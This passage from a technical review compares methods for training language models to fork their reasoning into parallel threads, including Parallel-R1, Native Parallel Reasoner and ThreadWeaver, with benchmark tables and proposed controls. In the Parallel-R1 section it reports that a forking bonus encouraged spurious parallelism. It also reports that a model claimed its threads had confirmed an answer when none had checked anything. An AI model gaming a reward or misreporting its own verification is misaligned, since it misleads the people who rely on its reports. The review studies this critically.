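Stitching avoids the repeated computation but makes the engine more fragile. Xie and Lian note that another request can push a thread's cache out of memory before the join, so the engine has to recompute it. They say this led the Multiverse researchers to limit how many requests the engine handles at once. In *Native Parallel Reasoner*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found more faults under heavy load. The engine sometimes freed the same memory twice and corrupted the context, and it counted only the longest thread toward the token limit. They fixed these faults while keeping the stitching and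 the mask, so the problems appear to lie in the implementation rather than the method. *Visual Para-Thinker* (2026) also merges caches when answering questions about images.

Stitching also depends on how well training can make up for the missing attention. Tachibana, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) measured this for retrieved documents in *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* They processed the documents separately, corrected the positions and joined the caches. On a 4,000-token reading test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 71.6 after ordinary training, 82.7 after training with separated documents, and 94.8 when the engine processed the full text together. Training with separated documents therefore closed about half the gap. At 124,000 tokens, with more than 200 pieces, the three scores were 1.9, 6.2 and 80.2.

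Stitching should harm reasoning threads less than this, because a fork usually creates only a few threads and they are supposed to be independent. In the 4,000-token test, joined caches did almost no harm when the model had to find a single fact, even without special training. The largest losses came on tasks such as following a chain of variable assignments. Stitching is therefore riskiest when the threads are less independent than the outlines suggest.

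Reprocessing repeats some computation at every join. Lian and colleagues identify two main sources of overhead: extra requests when there are many short threads, and prefill when the later threads are long. Neither became a bottleneck in their experiments. The overhead could matter more with very long threads, since attention computation grows with the square of the text's length. For moderate lengths, reprocessing seems more practical because it works with standard engines and gives the model text in the form it was trained on.

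### What imitation can teach about forking

Multiverse-32B learned the format quickly, by imitating 1,000 rewritten traces. Wu and colleagues report that it then forked in 76.0% of its answers on MATH500 and 45.8% on a set of logic puzzles. With so few examples, the model more likely learned to mark independent steps than to reason in a new way, though Xie and Lian consider the question open.

When to fork is harder to learn from examples, because supervised training never compares a forked answer with a single-threaded one. The model learns to fork where Gemini found independent steps, even if forking there saves no time.

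The results fit this account. Multiverse-32B forked less in longer answers, where a shorter critical path would help most. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to their data, which contained few traces longer than 16,000 tokens. On AIME, the amount of parallelism also depended on whether the prompt asked for it.

Some of the forks were also wasteful. Yang and colleagues print two correctly formatted samples in which the model counts the paths across an 8-by-8 grid that change direction exactly four times. In the first sample, the threads divide the work. Each counts the paths for one starting direction and finds 147, and the conclusion adds them to get 294. In the second sample, both threads work out the same patterns of horizontal and vertical segments, and the second thread goes on to count all 294 paths by itself.

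Imitation can also damage a model that already reasons well. When Lian and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the Multiverse data, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 76.0% to 62.2%. It fell only to 74.5% when they trained it on traces rewritten from its own solutions. The Multiverse traces came from other models, and they suspect that the unfamiliar style caused most of the drop.

Yang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as the next step, to explore and encourage more parallelism. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Execution for Efficient Code Localization* (2026) gives an example of what reinforcement learning can add to a system that runs several search tools at once to find the relevant parts of a program. After supervised training, the model used many tools at every turn, which improved its results but wasted searches. After reinforcement learning, it searched widely at first and then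 narrowed its search, and it got better results in less time.

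## Parallel-R1: what happens when forking is or is not rewarded

*Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to fork on general mathematics problems, which Pan and colleagues had done only for Countdown. The researchers, from Tencent and several universities, started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had not been trained as an assistant. They wanted to improve accuracy rather than speed. They also trained versions with and without a reward for forking, and comparing these shows how much of the forking depends on the reward.

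### Three tags and a curriculum

The model starts a fork by writing a Parallel tag. Each thread writes its reasoning inside a Path block, and a Summary block combines the results before the parent continues. The threads' full text stays in the parent's context, as in Multiverse. Unlike Multiverse, the format has no outlines, so the parent doesn't assign each thread its own task. The model is only prompted to write at least two distinct and independent paths.

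Zheng and colleagues built two variants:

- **Ordinary (Parallel-R1-Seen):** This variant keeps the model's normal attention, so a later thread can read an earlier one. A thread that reads a finished sibling has to wait for it, and the fork then saves no time.
- **Isolated (Parallel-R1-Unseen):** This variant uses an attention mask, adapted from Yang and colleagues, that stops threads from reading one another. It also gives each thread its own set of position numbers.

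For the cold start, Parallel-R1 asked a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to solve problems in the tagged format. The model produced valid tags in 83.7% of its traces on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but in none on DAPO, a set of 17,916 harder problems. Parallel-R1 therefore taught the format on easy problems and relied on reinforcement learning to carry it over to hard ones. Generating the examples took one prompt, whereas Multiverse had needed a five-step rewriting process. The examples include only the short solution the model wrote after it finished thinking, so they contain little of the trial and error found in long reasoning.

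The ordinary variant went through three stages:

1. **Cold start.** The model learned to imitate about 7,000 forked GSM8K solutions. Afterward it forked in 95.6% of its answers on the test problems.
2. **Reinforcement learning on GSM8K.** For 35 steps, an answer earned +1 if it was correct and contained at least one fork, and −1 otherwise. A correct answer in a single thread therefore scored no better than a wrong one.
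3. **Reinforcement learning on DAPO.** For 300 steps, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

Skipping the second stage lowered the ordinary variant's average score on four mathematics tests from 48.9% to 46.6%. The isolated variant scored 38.5% with that stage and 47.1% without it, so Zheng and colleagues left it out for that variant. They suspect that what the model learns under the mask on easy problems transfers poorly to hard ones.

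### Three rewards compared

Zheng and colleagues then trained the isolated variant on DAPO with three different rewards. The project page for *Parallel-R1* (2025) describes the first two:

- **Accuracy only:** 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **Parallelism reward:** the reward for a correct answer, plus a bonus if the answer contains a fork.
- **Alternating:** in every ten training steps, eight use the accuracy-only reward. In the other two, a correct answer with at least one fork earns +1.2, a correct answer without a fork earns +1.0, and anything else earns −1.0.

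| Reward | Parallel ratio | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 13.6% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 69.7% | 82.6% | 47.1% |
| Parallelism reward | 80.3% | 17.7% | 15.2% | 59.4% | 81.7% | 43.5% |
| Alternating | 63.0% | 19.0% | 16.3% | 67.5% | 84.5% | 46.8% |

AMC 2023 is an easier competition than AIME. For both competitions, the scores are averages over 16 answers to each problem.

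With the accuracy-only reward, the parallel ratio fell from 95.6% after the cold start to 13.6%, a clear case of serial collapse. The parallelism reward kept most of the forks, but the average score fell by 3.6 points, mainly because of a ten-point drop on AMC 2023. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a constant bonus leads the model to favor the form of its answer over correctness.

Parallel-R1 prefers the alternating reward, which kept the parallel ratio at 63.0% with little loss of accuracy, but the extra forks didn't raise average accuracy. Xie and Lian likewise conclude that the schedule greatly increased forking but barely changed overall accuracy. The alternating model did score highest on AIME 2025, by 1.3 points. But with 16 answers to each of 30 problems, random sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so this lead is weak evidence that the alternating reward improves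 accuracy.

The bonus of 0.2 looks small, but because GRPO scales rewards within each group of answers, its effect depends on how hard the question is. In this stage the model wrote eight answers per question. Suppose four of the eight are correct and two of those four contain a fork. In a step with the bonus, the advantages are:

- about +1.09 for a correct answer with a fork
- about +0.90 for a correct answer without one
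- about −1.00 for a wrong answer

Correctness matters far more than forking here. But if all eight answers are correct and four of them fork, the forked answers get +1 and the others get −1. Training therefore pushes hardest toward forking on questions the model already solves every time, where forking can't improve accuracy.

This may help explain why the isolated variant forked less often on harder problems in a later reproduction. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) retrained it in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, and it forked in 94.6% of its answers on MATH but only 54.6% on the much harder AIME 2025. The cold start could also have contributed, since all its examples were easy problems.

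### The comparison with plain reinforcement learning

Zheng and colleagues compared their models with two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base that they trained with GRPO but without forking. They trained one only on DAPO and the other first on GSM8K and then on DAPO.

| Model | Parallel ratio | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only, ordinary | 95.6% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 48.9% | 76.6% | 36.0% |
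| Plain GRPO, DAPO | 0% | 14.8% | 18.5% | 63.6% | 83.5% | 45.1% |
| Plain GRPO, GSM8K then DAPO | 0% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 66.4% | 82.6% | 45.3% |
| Parallel-R1, ordinary | 27.3% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 70.5% | 86.7% | 48.9% |

The ordinary variant had the best average, 48.9, which is 3.8 points above plain GRPO on DAPO (45.1). Zheng and colleagues report the relative gain, 8.4%. With either the accuracy-only or the alternating reward, the isolated variant also beat plain GRPO, by about two points.

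It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from forking. The plain GRPO models had no cold start, whereas Parallel-R1 was first trained on thousands of solutions from a larger reasoning model. Those solutions could have helped even without the tags. Parallel-R1 needs a control like the one for Multiverse, with the tags removed from the cold-start examples and the same reinforcement learning afterward.

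The ordinary variant also forked in only 27.3% of its answers. To produce the whole 3.8-point gain, forks at answer time would have to raise accuracy in those answers by about 14 points. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that some of the gain came from training that also improved single-threaded answers. One could test this by blocking the Parallel tag in the trained model and measuring how far its score falls.

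Qian and colleagues' reproduction found a much smaller gain. Averaged over the same four tests, plain GRPO scored 44.6%, ordinary Parallel-R1 44.8% and the isolated variant 45.4%. They were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to get the best out of Parallel-R1, and they used smaller training batches. Still, their plain GRPO score is close to the original 45.1%, while the ordinary variant's lead over plain GRPO shrank from 3.8 points to about a quarter of a point. The accuracy benefit does not seem robust.

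### Why the forks moved toward the end

Zheng and colleagues also tracked where forks occurred in an answer during reinforcement learning. They divided the position of a Parallel block's first token by the length of the whole answer. The average ratio rose steadily during training, which means the forks moved later in the answer.

Parallel-R1 interprets this as a move from exploration to checking. Early in training, the model is weak and needs several attempts to find a solution. Once it has improved, forking in the middle of the reasoning may introduce an error, so the model learns to solve the problem in one thread first and then fork to verify the answer.

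Position data alone can't establish this, because the average position can rise for other reasons, such as shorter threads. If an answer has 400 tokens before the fork, two threads of 250 tokens each and 100 tokens afterward, the fork starts 40% of the way through. If the threads shrink to 50 tokens each and nothing else changes, it starts at 67%.

Another possibility is that early forks disappear while late ones stay where they are. If half the forks start at 20% of the answer and half at 90%, the average is 55%. If the early ones disappear, the average rises to 90%, although no fork has moved or changed its purpose. An accuracy reward could easily have this effect. Training may discourage forks before the answer because they can make it wrong, but the reward has little effect on forks after the answer, which rarely change the result. Under the alternating reward, the model also gets the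 bonus for a late fork at almost no risk, so late forks are an easy form of spurious parallelism. They may therefore be common because they are harmless, whether or not they check anything.

Telling these explanations apart requires looking at what the threads do. Zheng and colleagues print two answers to the same problem, one from early in training and one from late. The problem is to add up all the bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In ordinary notation, b + 7 must divide 9b + 7, so b + 7 must divide 56. The possible bases are 21 and 49, which sum to 70.

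The early model forks almost immediately and explores two approaches. One thread works through the factors of 56 and finds both bases, while the other tries a different algebraic method and makes no progress.

The late model first finds 21 and 49 in a single thread, adds them to get 70, and writes that it should confirm the result. It then forks into two threads. The first is about which bases allow the digits 9 and 7. It concludes that b must be greater than 7, which is wrong (the digit 9 needs a base of at least 10), and adds that the problem already guarantees this. The second mentions an equation but doesn't solve it, on the grounds that the earlier method is simpler. Neither thread recalculates anything, yet the model writes in its summary that the fork confirmed the two bases. The model seems to have learned when a check is appropriate and how to word one, but it doesn't carry one out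 in this example.

Qian and colleagues give an example from their reproduction where a real check would have helped. The problem asks how many complex numbers z satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. Apart from zero, the solutions lie on the unit circle at angles θ for which 6θ is a multiple of 2π, so there are six, or seven with zero. The model made an algebra mistake, got 7θ instead of 6θ, and arrived at eight. It then forked, repeated the equation with 7θ in both threads, and wrote in the summary that all paths confirmed eight solutions.

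Isolating the threads from each other would not have prevented this, because each thread reads the parent's text, including the mistake, and can copy it. A more independent check would give a thread only the question, or the question and the proposed answer, without the working. The parent could do this in Pan and colleagues' system, where a child sees only the message it receives.

Both examples are single cases that the researchers chose to make a point. For a broader measure, Qian and colleagues took 1,156 forks, each with two threads, from their reproduced model at training step 200. They used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate how similar the two threads were in approach, structure and technique, and 61.8% of the pairs scored at least 0.9. The ratings come from one model, though the researchers reviewed its explanations by hand. If the ratings are roughly right, the two threads in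 most forks contained the same reasoning.

Qian and colleagues blame the outcome reward. All the threads come from the same model and start from the same text, and the reward depends only on the final answer, so each thread tends toward the most reliable approach. The missing outlines probably make this worse, since the parent gives the threads no instructions to do different things.

To fix this, they give a small extra reward when the two threads begin with different tokens. This raised the average on the four tests by about one point over their isolated Parallel-R1, and the threads shared far fewer words. They acknowledge that threads with different openings can still follow the same strategy.

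Checks that rarely correct anything are also common in models that don't fork. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching their first candidate answer. This text made up 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Most of it confirmed the answer, and usually less than 2% of it turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easier problems, much as the reproduced Parallel-R1 forked more on easier tests.

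So late forks might still improve accuracy. A gain of one to three points would be about as large as Parallel-R1's lead over plain GRPO. A direct test would stop the model just before a late fork, let it finish many times with and without the fork, and count how often the fork corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Until someone runs this test, the drift shows only that the remaining forks come later, and it is a guess that their purpose is verification.

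### Forking as a temporary training aid

Zheng and colleagues also claim that forking can be useful during training even if the model later stops doing it. A model that settles early in training on one way of working may never find a better one. They argue that making a model fork for a while forces it to try more approaches, and they call this phase an exploration scaffold.

Parallel-R1 tested the idea on the isolated variant. Training used the alternating reward for the first 200 steps, which kept the parallel ratio high, and then rewarded accuracy alone. The parallel ratio then declined, while accuracy on AIME 2025 kept rising to a peak of 25.6%, compared with 19.2% for the best model on that test in the two tables above.

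The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Parallel-R1* describes this as a 42.9% improvement over the sequential baseline. This implies a baseline of about 17.9%, higher than the 14.8% for plain GRPO in the main results. Perhaps Zheng and colleagues compared the peaks of both training runs. The absolute gain would then be 7.7 points, or just over two of the test's 30 problems.

A peak score tends to overstate a model's ability because the best result from repeated tests during training is partly luck, particularly with so few problems. The experiment also covers only AIME 2025, where Parallel-R1 had its largest relative lead over plain GRPO.

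A more basic problem with crediting the forking phase is that accuracy would rise while forking declined even if the first 200 steps had not helped. An accuracy-only reward should raise accuracy, and in the earlier comparison it also removed most of the forks. The result suggests that the model can do well on AIME 2025 with fewer forks, but it doesn't show that the earlier forks were the reason it does well.

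Several other training runs would help to settle the matter:

- **Accuracy-only reward from the start**, with the same cold start and the same total number of steps. If this run also reached about 25%, the forking phase would have added nothing. The accuracy-only model in the reward comparison comes close to this control and scored 17.7%, but it trained for 300 steps and its score is not necessarily a peak.
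- **Alternating reward throughout.** This would show whether the model has to stop receiving the bonus to improve. The 300-step version scored 19.0%.
- **The same cold-start solutions without tags**, followed by plain GRPO. This would separate the effect of forking from the effect of studying a stronger model's solutions.
- **A bonus for solving the problem twice in a single thread**, for the first 200 steps. If this worked equally well, the benefit would come from trying several approaches, and forking would be just one way to get it.

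Each comparison would need several runs with different random seeds, results on all four tests, and a stopping point chosen in advance.

Some indirect evidence comes from letting a model attempt each problem many times and counting those it solves at least once. If forking had helped the model discover a wider range of solutions, it should do well on this measure. With 16 attempts on AIME 2025, it did. Zheng and colleagues' alternating model solved 42.2% of the problems and plain GRPO 32.4%. Qian and colleagues found a smaller lead at 16 attempts, and it reversed as the number grew:

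| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 16.0% | 33.3% | 48.3% | 56.0% |
| Parallel-R1 (reproduced) | 18.3% | 38.5% | 47.9% | 50.9% |

By 256 attempts, the model that had never forked solved only one or two more problems, and Qian and colleagues did not repeat the two-stage experiment. Still, if forking had broadened the model's range, one would expect the forking model to solve more.

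Xie and Lian consider it unresolved whether forking improves accuracy when a model answers or is mainly useful during training. Tong Zheng, Parallel-R1's first author, has released the model from the end of the forking phase as *Parallel-R1-Unseen_Step_200*, so other researchers can rerun the second stage or continue with the alternating reward without repeating the first 200 steps. The remaining controls change those steps or the cold start, so they require training from the beginning.

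## Native Parallel Reasoner: training a model to fork in every answer

When Zheng and colleagues rewarded Parallel-R1 for accuracy alone, it stopped forking in most of its answers. Wu and colleagues released Native Parallel Reasoner (NPR) in December 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its training also ends with an accuracy-only reward, but its reported parallel ratio is 100%. This is because the training discards every answer that isn't in the parallel format, so the model never earns a reward for working without it.

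Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), designed NPR to teach a model to fork using its own answers rather than traces from a stronger model. They argue that a model trained on such traces, as Multiverse was, only learns its teacher's serial reasoning cut into a parallel format. They trained two four-billion-parameter Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and the older Qwen3-4B. They used the older model in its non-thinking mode, which skips the long reasoning before an answer, because they found it hard to train the thinking mode to reason in the parallel format.

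### Three stages of training

An NPR block opens with a guideline, a list of one-sentence plans. Each plan gets its own thread, called a step. The model then writes a takeaway, in which it compares the steps and decides what to do next. All the training stages use the same 8,000 problems with known answers.

1. **Learning the format.** Reinforcement learning teaches the base model to write valid blocks. A badly formatted answer gets a penalty of up to 2 points. A well-formatted one gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. An ordinary engine writes the steps one after another, so each step can read the earlier ones. The result is NPR-Zero.
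2. **Imitating its own best answers.** NPR-Zero answers each problem several times, and a filter keeps the answers that are both correct and well formatted. A fresh copy of the base model learns to imitate them, this time with Multiverse's attention mask and position numbers, so the steps can't read one another. The result is NPR-Beta.
3. **Reinforcement learning with real threads.** NPR-Beta practices in a repaired version of the Multiverse engine, which runs the steps at the same time.

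The first stage replaces the usual cold start. It is needed because simply forcing the format on the Instruct model cut its AIME 2025 score from 47.5% to 17.5%.

The filter in the second stage doesn't check whether the steps are independent. NPR-Zero wrote its second step with the first in its context, so the second may use a result that the mask later hides. Training on that text would teach the model to state results it hasn't worked out. BIGAI's model card, *Native Parallel Reasoner (NPR)*, includes a prompt with an instruction to write each step as if the model knew nothing of the others. That should reduce the problem, but it relies on the model following the instruction.

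### Parallel-Aware Policy Optimization

The third stage uses an algorithm that Wu and colleagues call Parallel-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO). It modifies DAPO, a variant of GRPO that shares its name with the problem set in Parallel-R1's training. DAPO skips questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. For each token in the remaining answers, it computes r, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With A as the answer's advantage, the token contributes

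min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

This is GRPO's clipping rule with separate lower and upper limits. With an upper limit of 1.28, for example, a good answer can raise the probability of a fork command from 1% to about 1.28% before clipping stops the increase. Wu and colleagues worried that clipping would block learning on the few tags that control forks and joins.

In PAPO, the contribution is

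(π / sg[π]) × A

where π is the token's probability and sg tells the training software to treat the denominator as a constant. The fraction always equals 1, but its gradient still pushes the probability up or down. Every token in a retained answer therefore takes part in the update, including the tags, plans, steps and takeaways.

Without clipping, reusing old answers could make training unstable, so PAPO uses each batch for one update and then generates new answers. This single-update rule probably matters more than the new formula, because on the first update after the model writes an answer, r is 1 for every token and DAPO wouldn't clip anything either.

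PAPO's reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no bonus for forking or speed. Two checks deal with invalid structures. The engine inspects each block before it starts any threads. After the answer is complete, a filter uses the attention mask and position numbers to detect structural errors, because a text-only checker had missed rare cases. PAPO leaves failing answers out of the update, whereas the first stage penalized them.

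PAPO also scales advantages differently from GRPO. Wu and colleagues found that once the badly formatted answers were gone, rewards within a group varied too little for the usual scaling to work. They still subtract the group's mean, but they divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If seven of eight answers to a question are correct, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives it −1.75 if half the answers in the batch are correct. Questions with lopsided results therefore have less influence than they would under GRPO.

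Wu and colleagues report no separate tests of these changes, so it isn't clear which of them PAPO needs.

### Genuine and imitated parallelism

Wu and colleagues consider parallelism genuine when the engine runs the threads at the same time and no thread can read another. The finished text can't establish this, because an ordinary engine can write three plans, then the first step, then the second with the first in view, and produce the same tags. NPR-Zero and the ordinary variant of Parallel-R1 both work this way. This saves no time, and it makes agreement between threads less informative, because a later thread may have copied an earlier one. Even the finished NPR model needs the special engine, and BIGAI warns that ordinary decoding won't reproduce the speedup.

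Wu and colleagues also object to serial fallback, where a model answers without any parallel block. Multiverse-32B forked less often on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, than on mathematics tests, and they take this as a sign that the model had not learned to fork consistently. But serial fallback is different from imitation, where a model presents serial work as parallel.

NPR's 100% figure is also ambiguous. The prompt in the model card requires the block format but allows a guideline with only one plan, and Wu and colleagues don't specify whether a single plan counts as "exhibiting parallel reasoning". If it does, the figure measures how often the model uses the tags, and some of those answers may contain no fork.

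### Accuracy against serial training

The main comparison starts from the Instruct model. The average covers eight tests, including HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | ZebraLogic | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Instruct model | 47.4% | 60.0% | 31.0% | 80.2% | 63.7% |
| Trained on Multiverse data | 42.9% | 46.7% | 20.8% | 60.2% | 50.1% |
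| Serial supervised training | 37.1% | 52.1% | 22.5% | 72.8% | 58.2% |
| NPR-Beta | 42.9% | 50.8% | 23.3% | 76.1% | 59.0% |
| NPR-Beta, then serial reinforcement learning | 49.2% | 57.1% | 26.3% | 78.9% | 62.0% |
| NPR | 50.4% | 63.3% | 30.8% | 81.7% | 65.0% |

The clearest result is that training on Multiverse's traces lowered the average by 13.6 points, compared with 4.7 for training on the model's own traces. This fits the earlier result of Lian and colleagues, who blamed a similar drop on the unfamiliar style of Multiverse's traces.

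Reinforcement learning then recovered the loss, but the final model is only 1.3 points better than the one Wu and colleagues started with. The headline gain of 24.5 points comes from the non-thinking model, which rose from 39.9% to 64.4%, and supervised training alone accounted for 19 of those points. This model has no serial control, and much of its gain may come from learning to reason at length, which its non-thinking mode had suppressed.

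The best evidence for forking is NPR's three-point lead over serial reinforcement learning, but both runs started from NPR-Beta, which had just been trained to fork. The serial run therefore had to unlearn a format that the other run could keep, and it finished below the original Instruct model. A fairer control would apply serial reinforcement learning directly to the Instruct model, with PAPO's batch scaling and single-use updates.

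With eight attempts per problem, NPR solved two more problems than the Instruct model on each of AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, but two fewer on AIME 2024. Each test has only 30 problems.

### Tokens per second and waiting time

On AIME 2025, NPR generated 2,980 tokens a second and the serial model 647, which gives the reported 4.6-fold speedup. The speedup was 2.9-fold on AMC 2023 and between 3.5-fold and 4.1-fold on the other three tests.

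These figures measure how fast the model generates tokens, but the user's wait also depends on how many it generates. If NPR's answer has twice as many tokens as the serial one, a 4.6-fold rate makes it only 2.3 times as fast. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a wall-clock speedup but don't compare how long parallel and serial answers take to finish. Lian and colleagues report speedups of up to 1.53, but they measure the critical path, so their figure can't be compared directly with the 4.6.

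### Whether a model should always fork

NPR's output shows why constant forking can be wasteful. In one example, a triangle has angles of 54° at A and 52° at B, two of its altitudes meet at H, and the task is to find angle AHB. The third angle is 74°, so the answer is 180° − 74° = 106°. NPR starts three threads that all reach 106°, then two more to check it. One checking thread muddles the angles and accepts the result partly because the other approaches had raised no contradiction.

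In another example, the model has to find where a function with nested logarithms is defined. One thread wrongly concludes that x = 12 needs no special treatment, while the other two correctly exclude it. The parent reworks some of the algebra in its takeaway and gives the right answer. The extra threads may have prevented a wrong answer.

In the ICML abstract, Wu and colleagues describe both adaptive decomposition and 100% parallel execution. The two are compatible if the model adapts the number and content of its threads. The researchers say that harder problems lead to broader exploration, but they give no thread counts by difficulty, and both printed examples use three threads followed by two.

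An adaptive model should sometimes answer without forking, either because the problem is easy or because each step depends on the last. Multiverse's low parallel ratio on logic puzzles could therefore be appropriate. But NPR-Beta beat the serially trained model on ZebraLogic by 3.3 points, which is some evidence against this, since the parallel format at least didn't hurt there.

Results from Zhang and colleagues give little reason to push the parallel ratio toward 100%. They trained versions of Parason, their eight-billion-parameter model, with different parallelism rewards. Across 12 versions, the parallel ratio ranged from 53.7% to 98.8%, while average accuracy on three mathematics tests stayed between 78.0% and 80.4%. In one series with a penalty for long critical paths, a stronger reward raised the ratio from 53.7% to 96.5%, but accuracy fell by one point and the critical path grew from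 13,400 to 14,300 tokens. Total output rose from roughly 18,000 to 25,000 tokens, so the extra forks added text without shortening the wait. The rewards changed more than how often the model forked, so these runs don't isolate the effect of forking.

Forking only at selected points may save more tokens and time. The method in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) first writes a single solution, finds the points where the model is uncertain, and samples alternatives from there. It matched the accuracy of ordinary parallel sampling with 7–30% fewer tokens and 38–57% less running time. However, the method does not train the model to choose where to fork.

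Parallel reasoning can also beat serial reasoning when both have the same token budget. *Rhombus* (2026) describes a system in which several proposers always run in parallel and write short cues for a synthesizer, with reinforcement learning training them together. At matched token budgets, it was 6.0% more accurate than long serial reasoning and took 39.4% less time. NPR has no such comparison. The Rhombus result compares only parallel with serial reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a system that always forks is better than one that forks when it predicts a benefit.

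NPR's format would make it easy to test whether constant forking helps. Since a guideline may contain a single plan, researchers could run the trained model with one plan per block, with at least two, and with the number left to the model. If constant forking helps, requiring at least two plans should match or beat letting the model choose, on both easy and hard problems, at equal total tokens and at equal waiting time.

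A second experiment would change PAPO to keep valid single-threaded answers and reward them by the same rule. The supervised stage would also need to include both kinds of answer, because NPR-Beta has only seen the block format and would otherwise rarely produce a serial answer to compare. If the parallel ratio still rose to 100%, that would be good evidence that forking improves accuracy on these problems. If the ratio fell as it did in Parallel-R1, the filter would be the more likely explanation for NPR's constant forking.

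## ThreadWeaver: rewarding a shorter critical path

Lian and colleagues at Meta, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco released ThreadWeaver in December 2025, and ICML selected it for an oral presentation in 2026. ThreadWeaver gives a bonus for a shorter critical path. Parallel-R1 gave its bonus to any correct answer with a fork, and NPR's training discarded answers outside the parallel format, but neither method checks whether a fork saves time.

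Lian and colleagues designed ThreadWeaver for the few questions that are hard and valuable enough to justify giving several chips to one answer. Those chips only help if the answer splits into threads. Most questions to a language model are fairly easy, and an operator can serve them efficiently by running many single-threaded answers at once. The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter Alibaba model that already reasons at length and solves 76.0% of AIME 2024 problems, so ThreadWeaver had to match a much stronger single-threaded model than Parallel-R1 did.

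### Outlines, threads and an ordinary client

The format follows Multiverse, with outlines that assign each thread its task. Lian and colleagues illustrate it with the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The parent states the distance formula and writes two outlines, one for the squared horizontal difference and one for the squared vertical difference. The threads return 36 and 81. The parent adds them to get 117 and simplifies its square root to 3√13. The parent continues from the threads' full text because the format has no separate conclusion section.

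The control program is a client that sends ordinary text-completion requests to the inference engine and has it reprocess the joined text, so the program works with standard engines such as vLLM and SGLang. An operator can also bypass the client and have the model write the threads one after another, with the same tags as plain text. This suits a busy server where total output matters more than how long one user waits.

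### The prefix tree used in training

One forked answer involves several requests, and the model has to learn what to write in each of them. Training on every request separately would repeat a lot of text. In the earlier puzzle, with a 400-token opening, threads of 900, 600 and 300 tokens and a 200-token ending, the requests look like this:

- the opening: 400 tokens
- the opening plus one thread: 1,300, 1,000 and 700 tokens
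- the opening, all three threads and the ending: 2,400 tokens

That makes 5,800 tokens, ignoring the question and the tags. ThreadWeaver merges the requests into a prefix tree, in which texts share a branch until they differ. The tree holds the opening and the 900-token thread once each. It holds the other two threads, which total 900 tokens, once directly after the opening, where the model writes them, and again after the 900-token thread, where the parent later reads them. The total falls to 400 + 900 + 2 × 900 + 200 = 3,300 tokens.

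The training software flattens the tree into one sequence. A mask lets each token attend only to the text on its own path back to the root, and position numbers count along that path. Each token therefore has the same context and position in training as in use, and the model needs no special mask after training. Supervised training also includes the complete answer as a separate example, which preserves the single-threaded mode.

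### From 959 traces to 17,491

The problems come from Polaris, a set of 53,291 mathematics questions. Qwen3-8B answered each question once and produced 36,296 correct, complete solutions. Lian and colleagues sampled 1,000 of these and had GPT-5 mark the parts that could run in parallel.

Multiverse had Gemini copy out each solution. ThreadWeaver has GPT-5 cite only line numbers, and a script cuts the text at those lines. GPT-5 then makes small replacements to remove references from one thread to another. For this step it sees only the first five and last five lines of the preceding thread, so it could miss a dependence on something in the middle. Finally, it writes the outlines, with instructions to plan only from the text before the fork and not to reveal results. After a format check, 959 traces remained.

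After eight passes over these traces, only 56.4% of the model's answers on AIME 2024 were well formed, meaning that every parallel block was closed and the thread markers were in order. The researchers then ran this model on all the Polaris problems with real parallel threads and kept the 17,491 answers that were correct and well formed. Training on these for one pass raised the well-formed share to 77.0%. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 74.0%.

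| Training traces | Parallel blocks per trace | Total tokens | Critical path | Average speedup within the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, single-threaded | 0 | 10,377 | 10,377 | 1.00 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 | 6.3 | 11,143 | 8,278 | 1.35 |
| Self-generated | 4.0 | 11,176 | 9,153 | 1.22 |

The self-generated traces are less parallel because Qwen3-8B had to plan each fork without the finished solution, which GPT-5 had. Their lower speedup therefore better reflects what the model could do at this stage.

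Learning the format lowers accuracy more when a model is still learning to reason. Lian and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without reasoning training. It scored 55.1% on AIME 2024 after training on 1,000 ordinary traces and 45.5% after training on the 959 rewritten ones. For the four-billion-parameter base model, the scores were 37.4% and 32.4%. Qwen3-8B itself lost only 1.5 points. In Multiverse's control experiment, there was almost no such loss, so its size may depend on how the traces are rewritten.

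### A bonus for correct answers only

Reinforcement learning then ran for 350 steps, each with eight answers to 16 problems. Xie and Lian explain why the reward does not simply count forks. If each thread earns a reward, a model can write many short, useless ones. If any fork earns a fixed reward, the model learns to fork when it doesn't need to. ThreadWeaver's reward for a correct answer is

r = 1 + min(0.5 × (1 − L_longest / L_total), 0.2)

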